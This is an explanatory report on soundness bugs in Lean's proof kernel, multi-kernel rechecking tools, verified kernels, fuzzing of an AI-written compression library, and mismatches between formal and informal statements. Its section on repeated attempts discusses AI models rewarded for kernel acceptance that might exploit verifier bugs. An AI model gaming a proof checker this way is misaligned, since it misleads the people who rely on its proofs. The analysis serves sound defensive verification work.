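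### Other kernel bugs found in 2026

Six days before Gopinathan's report, Lean's developers released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug also let a metaprogram prove "False", but only if the metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs, because it runs the submitted code in isolation.

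The Collatz bug was more serious. The exploit was in the definition itself, so it still worked after a tool exported the definition and passed it to a kernel running elsewhere. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that an attacker could use it even against comparator.

Tristan Stérin had searched for such bugs with Claude Opus 4.6 and found seven proofs of "False" in Rocq, but none in Lean's official kernel. Later discoveries showed that a failed search is weak evidence that a kernel has no bugs. After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. They found several more programming mistakes, all of which required metaprogramming to exploit. The developers fixed them all, and nanoda had none of them.

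One of the bugs found in August involved Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same statement are equal. For example, one can prove that some integer m satisfies m × m = 9 by giving either 3 or −3. Lean treats the two proofs as equal, so the kernel must not let anyone extract the number from a proof, since that would give 3 = −3. The kernel has a check to prevent this, but it sometimes failed to recognise that a value was a proof and skipped the check. According to the Lean Language Reference, nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, while lean4lean probably did not have the bug.

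Another August bug was in Lean's memory management. Lean counts the references to each object in 32 bits, and a program could make the count overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this overflow to prove "False".

Some false proofs that Lean appears to accept don't involve a kernel bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a very short "proof" that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked because of a fault in a low-level string function.

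### How repeated attempts magnify rare errors

A verifier that wrongly accepts one bad proof in 10,000 may look reliable, but a search program can easily make 10,000 attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is a correct proof, and assume the verifier accepts every correct proof. Let q be the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong is then

(1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q).

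With q fixed at 0.0001 and independent attempts, this gives:

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Average attempts until the first acceptance | Chance that the accepted proof is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.09% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 909 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 0 (the theorem is false) | 10,000 | 100% |

The verifier is equally reliable in every row, but an accepted proof of a harder theorem is more likely to be wrong because correct proofs are rarer. If the theorem is false, a single attempt has a 0.01% chance of being accepted, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts will be.

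The value of q here is only an illustration, and the real value depends on what the model writes. A model that used only ordinary Lean tactics would have had almost no chance of triggering the Collatz bug, because the elaborator checked the parameters. The chance is much higher for a model that writes metaprograms and is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts a proof.

Real attempts are also not independent. Submitting the same file again normally gives the same result, so resubmitting a bad proof does not make it more likely to pass.

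A model can also reuse a trick within a run. Suppose it finds one in 1% of runs, the trick gets 1% of the incorrect attempts in those runs accepted, and no incorrect attempt is accepted in the other runs. The average q is still 0.0001. For a theorem with p = 0.001, the first accepted proof is wrong in about 91% of the affected runs, or about 0.9% of all runs. This is lower than the 9% in the table, but the errors are concentrated in a few runs that are almost worthless. If the trick carries over between runs, or if training rewards it, the share of affected runs can grow quickly.

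Multiplying two kernels' error probabilities greatly underestimates the risk of accepting a bad proof when a model can look for weaknesses in both. The Collatz proof exploited a different bug in each kernel. If the kernels made independent mistakes and each accepted a bad proof with probability 0.0001, both would accept it with probability 0.00000001. At p = 0.001, only about one accepted proof in 100,000 would then be wrong.

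### How much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, blames the design of kernels like Lean's, arguing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that they have too much built in. In set theory or simple type theory, the kernel can start with a few basic principles, and other code can derive inductive types and recursive functions from them. Isabelle, for example, can define the even numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and contains k + 2 whenever it contains k. A bug in the code that carries out this construction may make the derivation fail, but it can't introduce a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step.

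This criticism applies strongly to the Collatz bug, since the faulty code would not have been in the kernel under Paulson's design. It applies less to recursive functions in Lean, because the elaborator already translates those into simpler constructions before the kernel checks them. Paulson admits that deriving everything from basic principles is laborious, and is not sure why type theories such as Lean's can't derive inductive types that way.

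Paulson also considers stored proof terms unnecessary. In the approach Robin Milner developed for proof assistants about fifty years ago, a theorem is a kind of value that only the kernel's rules can create, and the programming language enforces this restriction. Once the kernel has created a theorem, it does not need to keep the proof.

The usual argument for keeping proofs is that an independent checker can recheck them. Paulson replies that he knows of no case in which such a checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and that nanoda also accepted the Collatz proof. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every mistake in the kernel that Selsam's search had found. This only partly answers Paulson, because the search found those bugs before anyone noticed a disagreement between the kernels. But nanoda would have protected a user who ran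 both kernels from those bugs.

Some people had suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could write an exploit like Kumar's. In his postmortem, de Moura argues that this would not make Lean sound, because an attacker could still bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled proof files directly or altering the computer's memory. The kernel must therefore reject every bad definition by itself, in its own process. Proof terms make this possible, because another program can check them without running any of the code that produced them. In Milner's approach, anyone rechecking a theorem without a stored proof has to run the proof script again.

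The two positions are compatible because a small kernel can also check exported proofs in a separate process. Lean's developers are now simplifying their kernel, and Arthur Adjedj is working on even simpler ones. For users who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4. He mentions Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, as the ultimate choice.

Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the most important features of mathematics are its consistency and its reliability in support of science. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, while Anthropic's far longer proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days.

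Hales gives some reassurance about the underlying theory. In 1997, Benjamin Werner showed how to translate set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply one in the extended set theory, which would greatly surprise most mathematicians. But this result is about the rules on paper, so it can't rule out a kernel that omits one of the checks.

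### Rechecking with comparator

The Lean Language Reference treats any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious, and recommends comparator for such proofs. The user writes a "challenge" file with the theorem's statement and "sorry" in place of the proof. The model submits a "solution" file with the same statement and a complete proof. Comparator then does the following:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer.
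2. It exports the definitions and proofs to a simpler format.
3. It checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the exported solution to the kernel.

Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly. Lean places these files straight into memory and follows the addresses inside them, so a carefully altered file could compromise the checker before the kernel examined any proof.

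None of these steps stops a proof that exploits the Collatz bug. The statement can match the challenge, the proof needs no forbidden axiom, and the faulty kernel accepts the proof in the last step. An earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference acknowledged that comparator used only the official kernel. The current edition recommends "--paranoid", which checks the proof with several kernels. It also adds "unaligned AI" to the situations that call for this level of checking.

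The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* lists what the user still has to get right. For example, the user must not compile the solution outside the sandbox first, because the solution's code could replace the theorem in the challenge file with an easier one. The sandbox must also work, and the documentation includes an extra command to guard against a known weakness in it, which a newer version of Linux will fix.

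Comparator is weaker when the model must supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose the model has to answer "True" or "False" to a conjecture and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to its answer. The model could answer with the conjecture itself, which would make the proof trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation requires an additional check, possibly by a person, of any definition the model supplies.

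More kernels do not help if the challenge itself is wrong. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture, and it passed all six of comparator's kernel checks.

### Rechecking a whole project

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes "lake check", a command added in version 4.35.0 that rechecks a whole Lean project. The command exports the project and checks it in a sandbox, using the official kernel without most of its usual surrounding software. This guards against metaprograms that get a theorem past the kernel or interfere with it while it runs, but not against a bug in the kernel's own rules, because the recheck uses the same kernel.

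With "--paranoid", the command also runs four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects certain kinds of memory corruption, where the normal version might continue and give a wrong answer. Unlike comparator, "lake check" has no trusted copy of the theorem's statement, so the user still has to check that nobody has changed the statement.

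If one kernel rejects a proof that the others accept, either that kernel has failed on a valid proof or the others share a bug. De Moura asks users to report such disagreements, which are useful even before anyone knows which kernel is right. Agreement is weaker evidence, since nanoda and the official kernel both accepted the Collatz proof and one of the false proofs from August.

### A shared set of tests

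The Kernel Arena is a public collection of tests that check whether Lean kernels accept valid proofs and reject faulty ones. After the Collatz incident, Lean's developers added tests based on the exploit and on a related case that Adjedj had raised.

The results for one independent kernel, written in Rust, appear in Lean's *Checker "kiota"*:

| Type of test | Correct result | Wrong result | No verdict |
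|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty proofs to reject | 95 | 0 | 2 |
| Valid proofs to accept | 147 | 0 | 3 |

In another 30 tests, either answer is allowed. Kiota never accepted a proof it should have rejected, and it checked all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes. It neither accepted nor rejected a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. This is a much safer failure than a wrong acceptance, but it leaves users unable to use kiota as a second check on that proof.

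These tests make a new kernel less likely to repeat a known mistake, but they can't do much about mistakes that nobody has thought of. If none of the tests before July placed a faulty expression in a phantom parameter, a kernel could have passed them all and still had the Collatz bug.

### Kernels with a proof of consistency

Con-leche, a kernel written in Lean, is an attempt to rule out a whole class of bugs, including those that no test covers. Claude wrote the kernel and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Breitner. Specifically, Claude proved that every collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory.

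Roughly, a model assigns a set to each type and an element of that set to each value of the type. Since a statement is a type and its proofs are values of that type, a statement with a proof must have a nonempty set. The model assigns the empty set to "False". If con-leche accepted a proof of "False", the empty set would have to contain an element, which is impossible. This argument would have exposed the Collatz bug, because it would have had to cover the expression that the kernel never checked.

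Despite its extra assurance, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib. With eight threads, it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds.

The theorem rests on some assumptions, including that the set theory behind the model is consistent and that the proof is correct. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let through a false proof that con-leche is consistent. Rechecking the proof with other kernels reduces this risk. Kiota, an independently written kernel, accepted one of the valid tests in the Kernel Arena, named "con-leche". If this test contains the consistency proof, as its name suggests, kiota has confirmed that proof.

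The theorem also describes con-leche's source code, while the computer runs a compiled version. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still produce a wrong verdict. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The two kernels use different compilers and runtimes, so a fault in one compiler or runtime is unlikely to affect both kernels in the same way. But they share an algorithm and a consistency proof, so running both provides little extra protection against a mistake in that proof.

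Lean4lean may soon be a third verified kernel. At the time of the Collatz incident, it had the same bug as the official kernel in its handling of inductive types, which its correctness proof did not yet cover. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug, and in October he expected the work to take a few more months. Lean4lean closely follows the official kernel, so its proof should also provide evidence about the official kernel's design.

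When Adjedj changes the rules in Lean's official kernel, Breitner has to make the same change in con-leche and repair its consistency proof.

The largest projects are a problem for all these tools. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, but one project on the Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million, and some members of the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects this large. Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, which would avoid rechecking the whole project after a small change.

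## Faults found in a verified compression library

A program can fail even when the kernel is sound and every theorem about the program is true, because running it involves software that the theorems don't cover. This happened with lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used C compression library zlib.

In early 2026, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude write lean-zip, a readable Lean version of zlib. De Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes the experiment. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and worked with little human guidance. It ran zlib's existing tests on the Lean version, then stated and proved theorems about it. The work took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof, according to a talk summary by AI Engineer (2026).

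### What the theorems cover

zlib's main method, DEFLATE, shortens data in two ways. It replaces repeated text with a reference to an earlier copy, so "abcabcabc" can become "abc" plus an instruction to go back three characters and copy six. It also gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. The zlib and gzip formats each wrap the result in a header and a checksum.

The main theorem is about the zlib format. In simplified form, it states that for every compression level and all data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (1 GiB),

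decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

Claude proved similar round-trip theorems for gzip and for DEFLATE without a wrapper.

The size limit comes from fuel, a counter that a recursive function lowers at each call. Fuel works as a termination measure, but a function that runs out of it stops without an answer. The proof therefore has to show that the fuel does not run out, and Claude chose a size limit that made this possible. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. In *Lean*, a talk from March, de Moura (2026) described the code as proved "for every possible input", which is slightly too strong.

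The theorem also doesn't require the compressed data to follow the DEFLATE standard. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it, so the evidence that lean-zip can read other programs' files comes from the tests. Senjak (2018) had earlier written a formal version of the standard in Coq and proved that decompressing the output of a compression algorithm returns the original data.

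The theorem also does not cover files that lean-zip's compressor did not produce, such as a damaged download or a file from an attacker. The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives had no theorems.

### A night of random inputs

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, tested lean-zip by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of altered files and records any that make it crash. Many fuzzers keep the files that reach new parts of the code and alter those further.

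According to the post on kirancodes.me, Gopinathan had Claude run the test. To keep Claude from giving up early on code it knew to be verified, Gopinathan first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation. Gopinathan also removed lean-zip's optional links to the C version of zlib, leaving only the Lean code to test.

Claude built versions of the program that detect memory errors as they happen. It then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including the code for compression, decompression, and reading ZIP and tar archives. The fuzzers started from 359 sample files and ran the program 105,823,818 times. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities.

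Four inputs crashed the program. Gopinathan traced the crashes to two faults, neither of them in the code that Claude had proved correct.

### One unchecked number

Both faults can start from the ZIP field that gives an item's compressed size. lean-zip passed this number to Lean's file-reading function without comparing it with the size of the archive. A 156-byte file could therefore list a compressed size of several exabytes, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory.

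To read n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, because each array needs a 24-byte header. It does the addition in 64 bits, so a total of 2⁶⁴ or more wraps around to a small number:

| Claimed size n | Memory the runtime requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,024 bytes | enough room for the data |
| 4 × 10¹⁸ | about 4 exabytes | out of memory, and the program stops |
| 2⁶⁴ − 1 | 23 bytes | memory overflow |

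In the last case, even the header doesn't fit, so anything the program reads from the file lands outside the reserved memory. Such an overflow can corrupt other data and sometimes let attackers take control of a program.

The out-of-memory crash is a denial of service, because anyone who can submit a ZIP file can stop the program. The ordinary unzip tool avoids the crash by checking the claimed size first. The same check in lean-zip would have blocked both attacks, but the overflow would have remained in the runtime of every version of Lean 4 released until then. Gopinathan found the same mistake in the function that supplies random bytes. A fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan updated the post.

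A specification could have required the ZIP reader never to request more bytes than the archive contains. An attempt to prove this would have failed at the missing check.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the C code that Lean generated from lean-zip. Gopinathan compares this result with a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

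However, the clean result is only weak evidence for the value of the round-trip proof. The tools looked for crashes and memory misuse, and Gopinathan doesn't describe a check that decompressed files had the right contents. Lean prevents most memory errors in ordinary code even without proofs, so an unproved Lean version of zlib might have done just as well.

### Was it a bug in a verified program?

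Gopinathan titled the post "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug". Some readers rightly objected that this implies a mistake in the proof. Gopinathan acknowledges in the post that both faults, one in the runtime and one in the ZIP reader, lie outside what the proofs cover. Fixing them would leave every theorem unchanged.

The title is easier to defend if "this program" means the software that a user runs. A user whose program crashes on a 156-byte file gains little from learning which component was at fault. De Moura had also made the broad claim in his talk that Claude had "proved that the code is correct", without mentioning the unproved ZIP reader. Lean had proved the narrower claim that the decompressor recovers whatever the compressor was given, up to 1 GiB.

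Nobody had tried to verify the parser, so its fault is not an argument against verification. The runtime fault is a stronger argument, because even if Claude had proved theorems about every Lean function in the library, lean-zip would still have depended on the runtime's C++ code, and nothing in Lean's logic would have indicated that a very large array was dangerous.

### From the theorem to the machine

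When someone uses lean-zip to compress a file, the result depends on each of these links:

| Link | What it does | Status in lean-zip |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | states the round trip | a person has to judge whether it is the right statement |
| Compression and decompression functions | define the computation in Lean | proved to satisfy the theorem |
| ZIP reader | finds the files in an archive | not specified or proved |
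| Lean's kernel | checks the proof | trusted |
| Lean's compiler | translates the functions into C | trusted |
| C compiler | translates the C code into machine code | trusted |
| Lean's runtime | manages memory and reads files | trusted, and contained the overflow |
| Operating system and processor | run the machine code | trusted |

The proof treats a byte array as a mathematical sequence of any length. In the running program, the array is a block of memory that the runtime must reserve. The theorem applies to the running program only if the compilers and the runtime preserve the behaviour of the Lean functions.

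A Lean proof about something other than a Lean program doesn't need all these links. The Ethereum Foundation lists what people must trust in a set of Lean proofs about SP1, a system for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The foundation includes Lean's runtime for when someone executes a Lean program, but notes that this doesn't apply to SP1.

### A runtime fault that reached a theorem

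lean-zip's theorems remained true despite the overflow because their proofs didn't use the results of compiled code. Proofs that do use them, for instance to speed up a large calculation, are exposed to faults in the compiler and runtime.

Ilunga's short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, published on the blog of the security company Trail of Bits, used a fault of this kind. Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a string: a logical definition for proofs and native code for running programs. For a position extremely far into the string, the definition returned an empty string, while the native code returned the whole string. A proof that used both results could derive the contradiction that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

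The kernel worked correctly, because Lean had recorded the native result as an extra axiom, listed among the theorem's axioms. The company found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

### Proving the compiled code

Proving theorems about the machine code itself is one way to reduce how much must be trusted. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem did this for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

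The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library. The team turned these tests into specifications by requiring the tested property to hold for every input up to a set size, instead of checking it on many inputs. Claude then wrote the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

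According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. If OSS-Fuzz missed that many errors, 19 hours of fuzzing without a memory error in lean-zip's own code is only modest evidence that it has none.

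The theorems describe the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't silently invalidate them. If the compiler had introduced a memory error that some permitted input could trigger, the proof would have failed. The team still has to trust Rocq's kernel, the specifications, and its formal models of the processor and Linux. The models leave out multithreading, libraries loaded while the program runs, and hardware faults.

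The proofs also apply only to builds for RISC-V processors. Most personal computers and servers use other processors, which need different machine code, and a compiler bug could affect only that code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof for x86, which is more common but harder to model. It covers a complete Linux process, including the standard C library. The two companies behind it believe it is the first published proof of its kind.

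### Inputs up to 64 MB

Anthropic and Theorem's proofs cover every possible input up to 64 MB, including files that an attacker designs. Fuzzing could not try them all, because the number of possible files within that limit has more than 150 million digits.

A valid proof for inputs up to 64 MB does not guarantee that a program handles larger files correctly. Suppose a program multiplies the length of its input by 16 and stores the result in a signed 32-bit integer. For a 64 MB file, the result is about one billion, which fits. For a file twice as long, 134,217,728 bytes, the result is 2,147,483,648, one more than the integer can hold. A service that uses the library could stay within the guarantee by rejecting files over 64 MB before they reach it.

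A higher limit would not help with functions that the fuzz test never calls. The changelog in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists a fault, credited to Theorem, that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. It occurred only if a program read a header with an invalid window size, called one of two functions that restart or resynchronise decompression, and then requested the dictionary of recent data. If a test never makes those calls, a proof that it cannot crash on inputs of any size can be valid while the fault remains.

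lean-zip's 1 GiB limit has a different meaning. It applies to the original data, and the theorem guarantees the right output, but only for files that lean-zip compressed itself. A no-crash theorem covers hostile files but doesn't require the right output, so a decompressor that always returned an empty file could satisfy it. A no-crash theorem for lean-zip's ZIP reader would have covered Gopinathan's 156-byte file. Trying to prove it would have exposed both faults if the model had included the runtime and allowed requests for memory to fail.

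Anthropic and Theorem also proved some stronger properties. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the standard for the zlib format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both Claude's interpreter and CPython itself. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

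## Formal statements that do not say what was meant

lean-zip's theorems were true but narrower than some of the claims people made about the library. The same gap can open between a mathematics paper and the Lean code that comes with it. On 6 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company announced a large set of new results from an internal model, with Lean proofs for many of them. The release consisted of 722 papers in 372 groups, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

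OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. A reader might conclude that the papers with Lean code must be right. Xena's post of 12 November gives four questions to ask first, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes in full:

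1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can mostly settle the last three questions. Compiling the code settles the second, listing the axioms reveals a hidden "sorry", and the extra kernels that de Moura describes make a kernel bug less likely to go unnoticed. Answering the first question requires someone who understands both the paper and the Lean definitions.

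Some of OpenAI's papers come with Lean code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. This is true of about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems that have Lean code. (The post also says that around 45% of the papers have Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. It may be counting theorems in one place and papers in the other.) Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which the post calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result.

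OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It presented the code as accompanying the papers, and the post's guess is that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete. The 38 cases are the easiest kind of mismatch to spot. Finding a main theorem that is present but slightly wrong takes closer reading, and as of November, nobody had done this systematically for the whole release. The post gives no reason to expect that such a reading would find errors.

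### One statement too strong, one too weak

The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem given at the beginning allows a, b and c to be 0. Lean accepts it as a definition because a false claim can still be well formed. Excluding only a = b = c = 0 would not fix it, since 0³ + 2³ = 2³. The statement must require both a and b to be positive. A prover that also looks for disproofs will refute the faulty version at once.

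A mistake that weakens a statement gives no such warning. Karazoupis built an example from the Goldbach conjecture, which in one form claims that every even number from 6 upward is the sum of two odd primes. In simplified form, the misleading Lean statement is:

```
∀ n : ℕ, 6 ≤ n → Even n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
    (p + q) - n = 0
```

With ordinary integers, the last line would mean that p + q equals n. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The line therefore requires only that p + q is at most n, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every target:

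| Target n | 6 − n in the integers | 6 − n in Lean's natural numbers | Is 3 + 3 = n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | no |
| 20 | −14 | 0 | no |

Karazoupis checked the pair (3, 3) against 999,998 even targets using exact integers, and it failed to sum to the target in every case except 6. The proof uses the standard definitions of primes and subtraction, contains no "sorry" and adds no axioms. The six kernel checks correctly accepted it because the formal statement is true. Writing p + q = n instead would have stated the intended conjecture.

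A proof this short is obviously not a solution to Goldbach's problem, but the same kind of subtraction is easier to miss inside a definition that a long proof relies on. Testing the definition on a few numbers takes little effort, and here the target 20 alone exposes the mistake.

### A true theorem and an unchecked argument

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning the speed of the fluid becomes infinite at some point. The company published a written paper and a Lean proof. Scientific American reported that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness", and Quanta Magazine wrote that the certification gives mathematicians confidence in the result.

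Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that this confidence should not extend to the written proof. Their argument depends on separating three questions: whether Lean has proved the formal theorem, whether that theorem states the advertised result, and whether the Lean proof validates the written argument.

In one of their examples, the third answer differs from the other two. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a false proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn this proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean verified a proof of it, but the written proof is still wrong.

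| Case | Has Lean proved the formal theorem? | Is it the advertised result? | Does it validate the written argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldbach with truncated subtraction | yes | no | no written argument |
| OpenAI's paper 194 | yes, a corollary | no | not for the main theorem |
| The cubic polynomial | yes | yes | no, the argument is false |
| Navier–Stokes | yes | yes | no, at least two steps differ |

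Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct, but they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. As evidence, they cite two places where the paper and the code differ.

One example is Lemma 8.6. Given a smooth periodic function F of two variables with average zero, the lemma gives a function whose derivative in a certain direction is F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of this function using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The Lean estimate is therefore weaker and does not establish the paper's.

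However, the paper's estimate is easy to check by hand. F can be written as a sum of waves, where the wave with frequency k has size at most a constant times 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives multiplies that wave by up to about |k|ᵐ, and reversing the derivative in this direction can multiply it by about |k|. The resulting terms are at most about 1/|k|³, and their sum is finite in two dimensions. Lean's version has 1/|k|⁴, whose sum is also finite. So the stronger estimate holds, although Lean never checked it. The Lean proof reaches the same conclusion with the weaker estimate, so the theorem doesn't depend on the stronger one.

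The other mismatch is more substantial. To prove that two solutions of the equations must be identical, the paper bounds a term involving the pressure near the edge of a large ball. The written bound uses only the size of the difference between the two velocities, while Lean's bound also uses how quickly that difference varies from place to place. The paper's estimates are not enough to derive one bound from the other. Lean's proof also uses different inequalities and does not use a known theorem that the paper cites. It proves more in one respect, because its bound holds at every time and the written one at almost every time. Because the two arguments differ, checking the Lean proof would not have revealed a mistake in the written step.

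Bastounis and colleagues show ChatGPT pointing out both differences and describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. Two examples don't show how much of the paper Lean leaves unchecked, but they refute the claim that Lean has verified it line by line. It isn't clear that OpenAI made that claim. In its code repository, OpenAI promises formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper. That description is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes every numbered lemma, since Lemma 8.6 is a counterexample.

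Some papers now make the distinction themselves. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), which studies a different version of the equations, reports that Lean has verified both parts of one of its theorems. The paper adds that the formal proof "does not check these proof units" and follows the written argument only at some steps. Such a note takes almost no effort to write, and referees can use it to see which parts they still have to read.

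How much a flawed written argument matters depends on why someone wants the proof. A person who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the Lean version. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and a false lemma could mislead them even if the main theorem is true. Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) considers that belief basically an appeal to authority until a person has studied the argument and been convinced by it.

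### How far the impossibility argument reaches

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation into Lean is "harder than any computational problem". Their example is a textbook with a computer-generated list of polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, … with integer coefficients. The textbook defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

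The algebra is trivial if nₑ exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, nₑ does not exist and the remark has no meaning, so a faithful translator would have to refuse to translate it. To do so reliably, the translator must be able to tell whether nₑ exists.

With nine or more unknowns, no program can do this for every polynomial. For any program P, there is a polynomial whose equation has a solution for n exactly when P halts on input n. This follows from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method of deciding whether such equations have solutions. For that polynomial, nₑ exists exactly when P runs forever on at least one input. Even a device that could solve the halting problem would not be enough, because if P halts on every input, testing the inputs one by one would never end. Definitions with more alternating layers of "for every" and "there exists"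 are harder still, and there is no hardest level.

Lean does not detect a careless translation here. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so nₑ does not exist. Lean's function "sInf" returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, but returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses "sInf" therefore gives nₑ = 0 and rₑ = 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

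The theorem is correct, but it applies only to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a statement that none is possible. It does not apply to a translator that can answer "unknown", as RAINFALL does for termination, or to one that asks the author. A human translator following any fixed method would face the same limit. The theorem gives no estimate of how often ordinary papers contain such definitions.

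The translator often doesn't have to decide the question. It can define nₑ so that Lean rejects the definition until someone proves that a suitable n exists. This makes the gap visible, and the textbook should have included the same proof.

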